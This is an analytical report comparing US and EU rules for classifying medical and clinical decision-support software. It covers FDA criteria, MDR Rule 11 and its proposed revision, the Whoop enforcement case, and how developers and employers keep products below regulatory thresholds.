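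Of the 32 programs that the FDA lists as devices in its 2026 guidance, 23 fail the first of these input criteria, and the same 23 fail the second. The first is fairly easy to apply, because a grader only has to look at the program's inputs. But those inputs only roughly indicate how much harm the program could do.

### What it produces, and for whom

The third criterion depends on what the software produces and who uses it. A health professional is anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, including pharmacists and social workers as well as doctors. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is always a device, however mild the advice. An insulin calculator for people with diabetes, similar to the one IMDRF places in category II, fails the test partly because it advises patients.

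The output must also leave the decision to the professional. A program that ranks the treatment options for a patient with an irregular heartbeat meets this criterion. A program fails it if it takes a radiologist's score for a suspected stroke and indicates whether to start a specific drug, because the FDA considers this a "specific treatment output or directive". FDA officials said in the webinar that a list of options has no minimum length, and they thought a lone recommendation to do nothing would probably count as a directive.

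This part of the test is closest to IMDRF's scale for the significance of the information, but its cutoff does not exactly match a boundary between two of IMDRF's levels. A ranked list of treatments guides the next step in care, which IMDRF would probably call driving clinical management, yet the list can be outside American device law.

### Whether the professional could check it

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its label identify the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the method works, and how well it performed in studies. The output should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data.

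Two more examples show how much disclosure matters. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved drugs for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. The cancer program gives the oncologist the full study reports and points out those that best match the patient, so it is outside the definition of a device. The depression program does neither, so it is a device. Its maker could take it outside the definition by doing both and adding the label warnings, without changing the ranking.

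Software can qualify even if its method is complicated. In the webinar, an official said that this includes software built on deep neural networks, if it gives users enough information about its basis. None of the four criteria depends on who or what wrote the code.

A professional also needs time to check the software's output. The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because people in a hurry are more likely to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. The agency has no cut-off for what counts as time-sensitive. In the webinar, a researcher from Duke asked whether a developer could stay outside the rules by predicting further ahead, so that doctors had time to read the literature. The official replied that it depended on the condition and the setting. Under the 2026 guidance, a program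 that predicts heart attacks and similar events at some unspecified future time can benefit from enforcement discretion, but one that predicts them within 24 hours cannot.

The criterion is whether a professional *could* check the recommendation. A maker can meet it without showing that any clinician actually does, which is a question to test in trials.

### What leaving out seriousness costs

None of the four criteria depends on how ill the patient is or how much harm a wrong answer would do. The cancer program is outside the definition of a device even though a poor choice of drug could shorten a patient's life. A program that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection from the sound of a cough is a device, because it analyses a signal and gives a specific diagnosis.

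IMDRF's table would put the cancer program in the same category as the cough program or a higher one. The cancer program, which ranks drugs, would be in category III if its output drives care and category II if it only informs care. The cough program, which diagnoses sinus infections, would be in category II, assuming the condition is non-serious.

The best defence of the American line is that an oncologist with the studies at hand can catch a bad ranking, whereas nobody can check a diagnosis by listening to the cough again. Congress in effect used the chance of catching an error in place of the harm it would do. Both matter, however. For each wrong output,

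$$\text{expected harm} = \text{severity} \times (1 - \text{share of errors caught})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrong cancer drug does 200 times as much harm as a wrong answer about a sinus infection, and that nobody catches the cough program's errors. The cancer program's errors are then less harmful on average only if oncologists catch more than 99.5% of them. Oncologists might catch that many when the program suggests a drug for the wrong cancer. They are less likely to when it puts the top two drugs in the wrong order, though that mistake would usually do less harm.

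The FDA does consider seriousness when deciding how to treat software that fails the test. *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) limits the agency's oversight to device software that could endanger a patient if it did not work as intended. According to *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*, the agency also does not expect makers of minimal-risk software to register or apply for review. These policies reduce over-capture but not under-capture, because the FDA cannot regulate a dangerous program that meets the four criteria unless it uses one of the statute's exceptions.

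### How the FDA's reading changed

The FDA once planned to give the seriousness of the medical situation a larger role. Its 2019 draft guidance drew on IMDRF's framework. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* describes a plan not to enforce requirements for devices that merely informed care in non-serious situations, such as software that suggested possible allergens to a clinician. The final guidance of September 2022 omitted this policy. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) notes that the agency no longer based its interpretation on IMDRF's framework and mentioned it only in passing.

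The 2022 guidance was also strict about the form of the output, as Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of it despite the title, shows. The FDA relaxed several points in January 2026:

| Point | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation, not a list | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria |
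| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | Enforcement discretion for some scores, such as long-term cardiovascular risk |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail criteria 3 and 4 | Excluded mainly under criterion 4, though the FDA's examples still cite both |
| Medical information | What clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also other information whose relevance accepted sources support |
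| Explanation of the method | A summary of the logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user |

The changes followed more than three years of objections. In February 2023 the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked the FDA to withdraw the guidance. Epstein Becker Green's *Trade Group Pushes Back on FDA's Clinical Decision Support Guidance* reports that the group wanted software to be allowed to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and did not want urgency alone to make a program a device. The coalition accused the agency of an "end run around" the Cures Act, according to RAPS's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*. Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* describes a second petition, in which the law professor Barbara Evans argued that the guidance restricted doctors' speech.

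The FDA denied both petitions on 17 January 2025. Ropes & Gray's *The Biden Administration's Swan Song on Digital Health* (2025) summarises its reasons. The agency defended its opposition to single outputs partly by noting that Congress wrote "recommendations", in the plural. This argument is weak because a program that gives each patient's doctor one recommendation still produces many recommendations. The FDA answered the complaint about innovation by saying that new devices are worth little without assurance that they are safe and effective. It also denied that the software's outputs were protected speech.

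On 6 January 2026, the FDA kept its reading of "recommendations" but stopped enforcing many of the requirements that followed from it. It revised its policy on low-risk wellness products the same day. On 7 January it withdrew its guidance on clinical evaluation, which covered the clinical evidence that makers of medical software should gather. On 29 January it reissued the decision-support guidance after deleting leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of the third criterion. The reissued version still lists the clinical-evaluation document among the policies the agency intends to follow, but links to IMDRF's copy, so the document's status at the FDA is unclear.

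### The arguments over the 2026 change

Covington points out that the 2022 approach seemed to require a list of options even when only one was clinically appropriate. Such a rule could make software worse. If only one antibiotic suits an infection and the software must also list two poorer ones, a tired doctor might choose one of those.

The FDA also had little published evidence for the rule. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy, then the committee's senior Republican, asked what evidence of automation bias the FDA had reviewed and whether it had any reports of harm. He noted that many small medical practices had built their own tools and could now come under FDA oversight. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the agency still cites only one paper on automation bias, from a 2004 aeronautics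 conference. That paper's title refers to time-critical systems, so it supports the FDA's caution about urgent decisions, which the agency kept, better than it supported the agency's demand for a list when decisions were not urgent.

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) argue against the change in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They agree that the FDA had often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody has validated them, and the agency made the change without asking for public comment. Cassidy had made the same procedural complaint about the stricter 2022 guidance.

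The condition for enforcement discretion is also weak. Covington notes that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", and the developer is the first to judge whether only one option is. A faulty program may offer a single drug because it has wrongly ruled out the others. Strictly, that program does not qualify for discretion, but nobody outside the company has to review it until something goes wrong.

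Lawyers describe the change slightly differently. Cooley writes that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device, but the FDA promises only not to enforce the rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger think the result for developers is the same for now, but that the agency can change its policy.

Small differences in wording still matter, as two examples involving cancer drugs show. In 2022 the FDA listed as a device a program that named a specific chemotherapy drug for a patient, based on the diagnosis and biopsy. In 2026 it dropped that example and listed as a non-device a program that reports whether a patient belongs to the group covered by a drug's approved label. The newer program starts from the drug instead of the patient, but if someone ran it for every chemotherapy drug and printed the only match, it would do almost exactly what the 2022 program did.

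### The safety valve

Congress did provide a way to bring excluded software back under regulation. The FDA, acting for the health secretary, must find that using a software function would be "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". It then has to publish its reasons and evidence with a proposed order, allow at least 30 days for comment and issue a final order that identifies the function. In making the finding it must consider:

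- how likely and how severe the harm to patients would be if the function did not perform as intended;
- how far the function is meant to support a professional's judgement;
- whether the professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the advice;
- who will use the function, and in what setting.

Severity, which is not among the four criteria, therefore matters here. It is unclear whether the FDA has ever issued such an order. Its 2026 guidance mentions the power in a footnote but cites no order, and none of the 32 device examples depends on one. Cassidy complained that the agency had instead extended its oversight through guidance, without showing that serious harm was likely.

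The FDA would find this power hard to use because it needs evidence of danger, and makers of excluded software do not have to register it or report injuries. The agency would have to rely on hospitals, researchers or the press for that evidence. An order might suit a common type of function, such as one kind of drug calculator, better than a single clinician's program that few people know about.

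Congress also allowed the FDA to regulate software that meets the criteria for class III, the highest American risk class, even if it would otherwise be outside the definition.

### The dose calculator and the message sorter

The dose calculator reads a patient's age, sex, weight and one creatinine result. These are all medical information, so the calculator meets the first two criteria. Its users are clinicians, but its output is harder to classify. The FDA excludes software that recommends how to use a drug in line with its current label, as the calculator does. But "Halve the daily dose" also looks like a specific treatment directive. If the FDA treated it as one, the agency would probably still choose not to regulate the calculator, because the label gives only one dose for this patient.

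Whether the calculator meets the fourth criterion depends on what its screen shows. If it shows only a dose, the clinician has nothing to review. If it also showed the formula, the patient's values and the date of the drug label, a colleague would have some chance of noticing that the factor of 0.85 for women was missing. Adding these details would take almost no work, and it may be the most useful change that the American test could prompt this builder to make. The calculator would still fail the criterion if clinicians used it for decisions too urgent to allow a check.

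Even a calculator that showed only the dose might escape enforcement. Medmarc reports that the FDA uses enforcement discretion for simple calculations that are routine in clinical practice, partly because people can do them by hand. Similarly, *Appendix 2*, the British guidance on clinical calculators, says that calculators are unlikely to be devices if their results are easy to verify. Its examples include basic arithmetic and formulas with a few variables. The Cockcroft–Gault formula fits that description. In the European Union, by contrast, the calculator is a device.

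The American and British policies both rely on users being able to do the calculation by hand. But people use a calculator to avoid doing that, and the version without the 0.85 is as easy to verify as the correct one. If the clinician put the calculator on a public page for patients, it would fail the third criterion and become a device under American law, whatever the screen showed.

The message sorter meets the first two criteria as long as it reads only text, because patients' descriptions of their symptoms are medical information. It would fail the first if it began to analyse photographs of rashes. When it passes a message to the nurse, it arguably supports a professional's decision, but its job is to pick out urgent cases, and the FDA treats alerts about life-threatening conditions as device functions. When it closes a message, it fails the third and fourth criteria because it gives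 no professional a recommendation to review.

Software that fails these criteria may still be excluded, because Congress excluded other kinds of software too. Section 520(o)(1)(A) excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, including appointment schedules, admissions and "practice and inventory management". The rota script clearly qualifies. The clinic might argue that the sorter does too because it manages an inbox, but judging medical urgency from symptoms is hard to describe as administration. If the argument succeeded, the FDA could not use the safety valve, which covers patient records, the handling of test results and decision support, but not administrative software. To regulate the sorter, the agency would have to show that it met the criteria for class III.

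## Attaching duties to risk classes: the European rule and its revision

The European Union has no counterpart to the American exclusion for decision support. Software that passes the Medical Device Coordination Group's five qualification steps is a medical device, even if a doctor could easily check its output. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets the class of most medical software. Unlike IMDRF, which left others to decide what each of its categories should require, European law attaches duties to every class, so a one-step difference in class can delay a product by a year or more.

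### The current rule

Rule 11 covers three groups of software:

1. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen someone's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible damage to health.
2. Software that monitors the body's processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs that could change in a way that puts the patient in immediate danger.
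3. All other software is in class I.

When a program fits more than one description, the strictest applies.

The rule classifies decision-support software only by the harm that a decision could do, regardless of how directly the output leads to that decision. Read literally, it would put the dose calculator in class III, because too much enoxaparin can cause fatal bleeding. Much routine prescribing software would also be in class III.

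The Medical Device Coordination Group avoids that result in its guidance, which makers usually call MDCG 2019-11. An annex matches Rule 11 to IMDRF's two scales. The IMDRF categories are in brackets:

| Situation | Treat or diagnose | Drive | Inform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III (IV) | IIb (III) | IIa (II) |
| Serious | IIb (III) | IIa (II) | IIa (I) |
| Non-serious | IIa (II) | IIa (I) | IIa (I) |

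The unofficial formula for IMDRF's table needs only one change to fit this one. With the European classes numbered from 1 (class I) to 4 (class III), and the same scores *a* and *b* for significance and situation,

$$\text{class} = \max(2,\; a + b - 2)$$

All three of IMDRF's category I cells are now in Europe's class IIa, leaving none in class I. IMDRF graded the program that predicts migraine in healthy people below the one that predicts strokes and heart disease, but Europe puts both in the same class.

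The wording of the rule puts most medical software in class IIa or higher. Software already needs a medical purpose to qualify as a device. To reach class IIa, it only has to provide information for a decision about diagnosis or treatment, as most software with a medical purpose does. The guidance's example of a program that stays in class I is an app that helps people conceive by predicting ovulation.

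The German law firm Gleiss Lutz writes in *Radical simplification of the MDR and IVDR* that virtually no medical software is in class I under this rule. Another firm, Baker McKenzie, notes that even most apps that patients use to manage their own conditions are in class IIa. These are lawyers' judgements, not counts of products, but they are plausible because the classification table has no class I cell. The European Commission's own evaluation at least partly supports them. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the evaluation found "unnecessary up-classification", particularly of software that contributes only indirectly to clinical decisions or has little effect on patients.

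### What each class owes

The maker of a class I product still has to evaluate the clinical evidence, keep technical documents, run a quality management system (written procedures for designing, testing and correcting the product) and report serious incidents. The main difference for higher classes is that an outsider also has to agree that the product meets the requirements.

| Class | Outside check before sale | Safety reports now | Safety reports as proposed |
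|---|---|---|---|
| I | None; the maker signs the declaration | When necessary | No change |
| IIa | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the documents for a sample of the maker's devices | At least every two years | When necessary |
| IIb | The same, with a denser sample | Every year | After one year, then every two years |
| III | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the documents for every device | Every year | After one year, then every two years |

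The reporting intervals for the higher classes come from the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, which summarises the reform because EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland.

Duties increase more between classes I and IIa than between the higher classes. A maker moving from I to IIa has to find a notified body, pay it and wait for its assessment. A maker moving from IIa to IIb already has one, and faces more sampling and more frequent reports. Assigning a class that is too high or too low therefore has much larger consequences at the boundary between I and IIa than higher up, and Rule 11 puts nearly all software in class IIa or higher.

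A notified body audits the maker as well as the product, which creates a further difficulty for AI-built tools. A software company has procedures that an auditor can inspect. The clinician who built a dose calculator with a coding assistant has none, and would have to set up something like a company before the audit could start.

### The queue for notified bodies

Notified bodies were short of capacity early on. When the Commission proposed giving manufacturers more time in January 2023, it reported that notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates by October 2022. Certification commonly took 13 to 18 months. These figures cover devices of every kind, from hip implants to phone apps, and are now four years old, so they are better evidence of the early shortage than of today's backlog.

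The EU responded by extending the transition. Devices with approvals under the older directives had until May 2024 at the latest to meet the new rules. A 2023 amendment moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for class III devices and many implants, and to the end of 2028 for most others. The 2028 deadline also applies to software that was declared class I under the earlier directive but now needs review by a notified body. To qualify for the extension, a maker had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by September 2024.

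In *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, Borrás calls the repeated extensions a temporary fix that eased shortages without resolving their causes. Old and new software also face very different rules under the extensions. A company that declared its program class I in 2020 may be able to sell it without a notified body's certificate until the end of 2028, while a clinician who finished a similar program last week needs a certificate first. The company loses the extra time if it significantly changes the program's design or purpose, so it has a reason to leave an outdated algorithm unchanged.

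Baker McKenzie describes a draft regulation of December 2025 that would cap the assessment itself at 255 days, or 165 if the notified body audits the maker and checks the product in parallel. Time the maker spent answering questions would not count toward the limit. A 255-day assessment would take 85 times as long as writing a program in three days, which is about how long most of Blashki's apps took.

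The EU's published cost totals cover the whole device industry. The Commission expects its reform to save €3.3 billion a year, including €2.4 billion in administrative costs, according to the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025). The Commission also wants notified bodies to cut their standard fees by at least half for the smallest firms and by at least a quarter for small ones. Over-capture can also delay patients' access to devices, which a maker's accounts would not show. The Commission's evaluation linked such delays to the current system, according to *Medical devices*, a note by Amand-Eeckhout (2026) for the Parliament's research service.

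### The proposal of December 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Rule 11 as part of a wider simplification. *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports a talk by Nada Alkhayat, a policy officer at the Commission, who said that the new rule should match IMDRF's table and stop software from being placed in a high class when it has little effect on patients. She also said that putting such a table into words is "very complicated", especially in legal language, and invited suggestions.

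The new wording is in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament* (2025). It starts from class I for software whose output "confers a clinical benefit" and serves a purpose such as diagnosis, treatment, prevention or prediction. It then lists the exceptions. Some of them name only a situation, while others name a situation together with a use from IMDRF's other scale:

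| Class | Situation alone | Situation and use together |
|---|---|---|
| III | Critical, with a risk of death or irreversible deterioration | – |
| IIb | Serious, with a risk of serious deterioration or surgery | Driving care in a critical situation |
| IIa | Non-serious | Driving care in a serious situation; informing care in a critical or serious one |

Lawyers disagree about the proposal's effect. Gleiss Lutz think it makes class I the general rule, which they call a fundamental change, but they warn that the wording about non-serious situations could negate this. Baker McKenzie think class I becomes possible, but that the proposal leaves too much room for interpretation. The UK government expects software to move to a lower class. Borrás concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above, even in non-serious situations.

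Read literally, the text supports Borrás. Every situation is critical, serious or non-serious, so every program used for a disease or condition meets at least one exception. A program in a non-serious situation is in class IIa whatever it does. The nine cells get the same classes as under the current guidance, and almost no program falls in class I, the class the rule begins with.

The result could be stricter than today's. A program that merely informs care in a critical situation fits the class IIa exception for informing, but it may also fit the class III exception, which doesn't specify a use. The proposal keeps the principle that the strictest matching description applies. The program's class would then largely depend on whether the "risk of causing" death has to come from the software's output or can come from the patient's illness alone. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11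 for medical device software*, a position paper from a trade association for medical imaging and health software, lists "risk of causing", "inform" and "drive" as too open to interpretation.

The argument for the opposite reading is that the Commission can't have meant this. There would be no reason to start the rule from class I if "non-serious" covered every use, or to list driving and informing separately if "critical" and "serious" did. The text makes sense if the exceptions that name only a situation apply only to software that *treats or diagnoses*, the top level of IMDRF's scale. On this reading, the migraine program, which drives care in a non-serious situation, would drop to class I.

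Even so, only two of the nine cells would change, the ones for driving and informing care in non-serious situations. IMDRF's lowest category has a third cell, for software that informs care in a serious situation, and the proposal expressly keeps that one in class IIa. So neither reading reproduces IMDRF's table. Neither shows that most software would fall to class I either, because that depends on how many products fall in those two cells. Borrás's reading fits the wording better, though the more generous one fits the stated aim. A maker deciding today would be rash to rely on the aim, because a wrong guess means selling an uncertified device.

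The matrix is not that hard to put into words. With IMDRF's categories matched to the European classes in order, the rule could read:

- **Class III:** software that treats or diagnoses in a critical situation.
- **Class IIb:** software that treats or diagnoses in a serious situation, or drives care in a critical one.
- **Class IIa:** software that treats or diagnoses in a non-serious situation, drives care in a serious one, or informs care in a critical one.
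- **Class I:** all other medical software.

Legislators could also include the table in the rule itself. Either way, people would still argue about whether a given program drives or informs, as they do under N12, but they would no longer have to argue about what the rule says.

Because of the phrase "confers a clinical benefit", a maker who claimed no such benefit could also argue that Rule 11 did not apply. The regulation counts software as an active device, and another rule puts any active device that no other rule covers in class I. If that argument succeeded, the clinic might get a lower class for the message sorter by saying that it benefits staff and not patients. COCIR wants the phrase removed.

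### Lighter duties within the classes

The proposal would also reduce the duties for classes IIa and IIb, however Rule 11 is read. A notified body would examine the documents for one representative device, and for class IIa it could skip the account of how the maker designed it. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Audits could take place every two years instead of every year if earlier ones went well and no safety concerns had come up. A maker and a notified body could also agree in advance on changes that the maker could later make without seeking approval, which would suit software that changes often.

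If Borrás is right about the classes, most of the relief for software makers would come from these changes. But with longer gaps between reports and audits, a fault that appears only after release, such as an outdated dosing cut-off, could go unnoticed for longer.

The boundary between classes I and IIa also matters under the EU's AI Act, which imposes its high-risk duties on AI devices that need a notified body. Baker McKenzie point out that a device moving down to class I could escape those duties too. The Commission had wanted to exempt medical devices from most of the Act, but Gleiss Lutz report that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed in May 2026 to keep them in. An AI model wrote the dose calculator's code, but the calculator uses no AI when it runs, so the Act should not affect it.

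### Where the proposal stands

The proposal was still not law in December 2026. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that a vote in Parliament was due in December. By early December, Parliament's health committee had approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 8 December.

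TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued the same day by the association of German inspection companies, welcomed some of the Council's position but warned that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. The association would rather offer lighter and cheaper checks to manufacturers that have proved their quality than lower the requirements for everyone. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from the checks, which is a reason for caution about the warning. The suggestion is still worth considering, though it offers little to someone building a first tool, who has no record yet.

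Parliament and the Council still have to agree on one text, and Rule 11 could change again. Baker McKenzie expected adoption in the second quarter of 2027, with most changes applying about six months later.

### The American classes

The United States also has risk classes, but it defines them by the controls a device needs. In class I, general controls such as registration, labelling rules and injury reports are enough. A class II device also needs special controls, such as a particular performance test or a warning on the label. A device that supports life or carries a high risk belongs in class III and needs a full application if neither kind of control gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness.

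Most makers classify a product by finding a similar one already on the market and taking its class, rather than by reasoning from these definitions. For most class II devices, the maker then files a 510(k) to show the similarity. A product with no predecessor starts in class III by default, and a maker who wants a lower class usually files a De Novo request.

This saves makers from arguing over "drive" and "inform", but it can group products that have little in common. The FDA handles drug-dose calculators under a class II regulation written for calculators that predict lung function. The method is also only as good as the earlier decision, and it helps little with a tool like the message sorter, which may have no close predecessor. The nearest products are probably programs that move urgent scans up a radiologist's list, but the radiologist still reads the rest. The sorter closes the messages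 it ranks low, so equivalence would be hard to argue.

### Grading the dose calculator

The dose calculator drives care, in a situation that a grader could call serious or, for frail patients on blood thinners, critical.

| System | If the situation is serious | If the situation is critical | Outside check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Rule 11, with the guidance | IIa | IIb | Notified body |
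| Proposed Rule 11 | IIa, or IIb on the strictest reading | IIb, or III on the strictest reading | Notified body |
| United States | Probably unregulated if the screen shows the formula and inputs; otherwise class II | The same, unless the decision is too urgent to check | None if unregulated; a 510(k) if the FDA enforces class II |

The rewritten rule would not lower the calculator's class on any reading. If the clinician offered it to other hospitals, it would need a notified body's review with or without the reform, though the reform would make that review lighter and perhaps cheaper. A hospital that made the calculator only for its own patients might avoid the review through an EU exemption for in-house devices.

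In Europe, an outside reviewer would therefore have a chance to find the missing 0.85 before anyone used the calculator, whereas in the United States the clinician could start using it at once and leave colleagues to notice the error.

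## How developers have kept products below the line

A European clinician who wanted to share the dose calculator without involving a notified body could remove the dosing advice and leave a page that teaches students the formula. That would be lawful redesign, because the product would have changed. The clinician could instead keep the advice and argue that simple arithmetic should not count as a medical device, as British guidance suggests, which would be an honest disagreement over the rule. But if the clinician kept the advice, wrote "for education only" at the top and sent the link to every ward, that would be misdescription, because the stated purpose would not be the real one.

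In each case the calculator stays out of review, and an outsider may struggle to tell whether the reason was redesign, disagreement or misdescription. A regulator should respond differently to each. Redesign may be what the rule was meant to encourage, while a disagreement calls for a clearer rule and misdescription calls for enforcement.

### Wording the purpose: Whoop's blood-pressure feature

Whoop sells a wristband that tracks sleep and exercise. In 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which gives the wearer a daily estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure. Healthcare Dive reports that the estimate comes from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Whoop did not ask the FDA to clear the feature. It relied on another of the exclusions Congress wrote in 2016, for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

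The FDA rejected that argument in its *Warning Letter* (2025) of 14 July, judging the product's intended use by its design as well as the company's words. The agency reasoned that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and Whoop displayed it on a gauge with green, yellow and orange zones indicating a target range. The FDA had already cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis. Whoop's disclaimers could not outweigh the design, and the agency had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor their hypertension. Whoop's website also weakened its case by promising "medical-grade" insights.

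The FDA also denied that the feature was low-risk. If the band gave someone with hypertension a falsely low reading, that person might blame a high reading at the doctor's office on nerves and go untreated.

Whoop replied that wearables commonly report measurements such as breathing rate without FDA clearance, according to HLTH (2025), a health-industry outlet. It added that it had obtained clearance for its electrocardiogram feature, so it was not avoiding the FDA altogether. The comparison is partly fair, because doctors also use breathing rate, but they diagnose hypertension largely from the blood-pressure number itself, so a wearer can easily mistake the estimate for a diagnosis. Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reports that the company refused in August to switch the feature off.

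The FDA then moved the line. Its revised wellness policy of January 2026 lets a non-invasive wearable report blood pressure as a wellness product if the product is low-risk and meets several conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) sets out:

- The maker does not intend it to diagnose, prevent or treat a disease.
- The maker does not intend it to replace a device that the FDA has authorised.
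- Nothing in its claims, functions or outputs prompts or guides a specific clinical action.
- It does not show values that mimic clinical ones, unless the maker has validated them.

Some of the new boundaries depend on what a maker says about its product, and others on the product's hardware. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) gives the example of a wearable that estimates blood glucose to show the effects of food. It can be a wellness product if the maker warns people with diabetes or pre-diabetes not to use it. A version that takes its readings through tiny needles cannot be a wellness product, whatever its maker claims.

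In its June *Closeout Letter* (2026), the FDA told Whoop that it did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", citing changes to the product and its labelling as well as the new policy. Healthcare Dive reports that Whoop had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that it would not seem to classify blood pressure clinically. In Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, a company spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" and said they did not affect the feature's benefits.

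A new dial is a small but real change. A green zone signals to a lay person that a reading is fine, while a plainer display leaves more of that judgement to the wearer. But the new dial does not make the estimate more accurate, so the falsely low reading that worried the FDA in 2025 can still occur. Under the new policy, the maker should have validated its values, but the FDA does not plan to check this before sale.

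Most of the case looks like honest disagreement. Whoop met the FDA twice before the warning and told the agency openly what the feature did. The rule was also under political pressure. Weeks before the warning, the US health secretary, whose department includes the FDA, had told Congress that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025, *Blood Pressure Rising*).

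### Declaring the lowest class

Under the directive that preceded the Medical Device Regulation, European makers of medical software could avoid review if their product fell into class I, where the maker signed its own declaration. The directive put diagnostic software in class IIa if it allowed "direct diagnosis" or monitored vital bodily processes, but much other software fell into class I.

Symptom checkers were hard to classify under this scheme. They ask people about their symptoms, list possible causes and suggest whether to see a doctor. A maker could argue that the app only offered information and left the diagnosis to someone else. Babylon Health, a British company, placed its symptom checker in class I, so no notified body had to examine it before patients used it.

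Whether such a declaration was wrong depends on what "direct" means. If the app tells a woman with chest pain that she is probably having a panic attack, that is the only diagnosis she will get if she stays at home, but not if she takes the list to a doctor that afternoon. The question doesn't arise under Rule 11, which also covers indirect help with a diagnosis.

It is uncertain how many makers chose the wrong class. The number of apps that later had to move to a higher class would be a poor estimate, because an app can need a notified body today even if its maker applied the old rule correctly. An accurate count would have to check what each app did against the rule in force when its maker signed the declaration. It would also have to separate makers who misread "direct" from those who knew patients were relying on the app but described it as information.

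### Designing to the letter of the rule

Developers can also change a product so that it satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats the rule's purpose. The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support objected to programs that give a single recommendation. The standard complaint was that this gave a developer whose program had one good answer a reason to add some worse ones.

The dose calculator could show this after the clearance result:

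*Below 30: halve the daily dose.*

To look less like a directive, it could show this:

*Options: halve the daily dose; keep the full dose and monitor; ask a pharmacist.*

The longer version takes a minute to write and appears to leave more of the decision to the clinician. It also presents the full dose as a reasonable choice, although the label advises against it for this patient.

The FDA's rule had a sensible aim, since a list of real alternatives can make a doctor stop and think. The agency used the list as a proxy for that thinking because it could count the options on a screen more easily than it could tell whether anyone was considering them. Developers who padded their lists would have been following the rule without misdescribing their products. The complaint identifies this incentive but does not measure how many developers acted on it. The FDA's 2026 revision removed much of the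 incentive.

### New York's hiring law

The best measurements of self-exemption come from outside medicine, under New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023 the law has applied to software that helps employers screen job applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

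The law applies only if the software "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, it does so when the employer:

- relies only on the software's score, ranking or similar output;
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion; or
- uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision.

Suppose the law applies to an employer that chooses among interviewed candidates by combining a software score, weighted at 51%, with an interview mark, weighted at 49%. If the employer changes both weights to 50%, the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, and the employer can conclude that the law does not apply, even though it would hire nearly all the same people. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties because of an internal process that no applicant can see.

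In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) examined how much employers had disclosed under the law. In late 2023 they had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for up to half an hour per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York, 14 (about 5%) had published an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs, and the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

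The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer for which no audit was found might not use such software, might have decided that its software is exempt, or might have put the audit where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, which is lawful redesign.

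Some employers had another reason not to publish an audit. The law sets no limit on how unequal a tool's results may be, but an audit showing a large gap could help a rejected applicant sue. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for audits of tools covered by the law and then declined to publish them.

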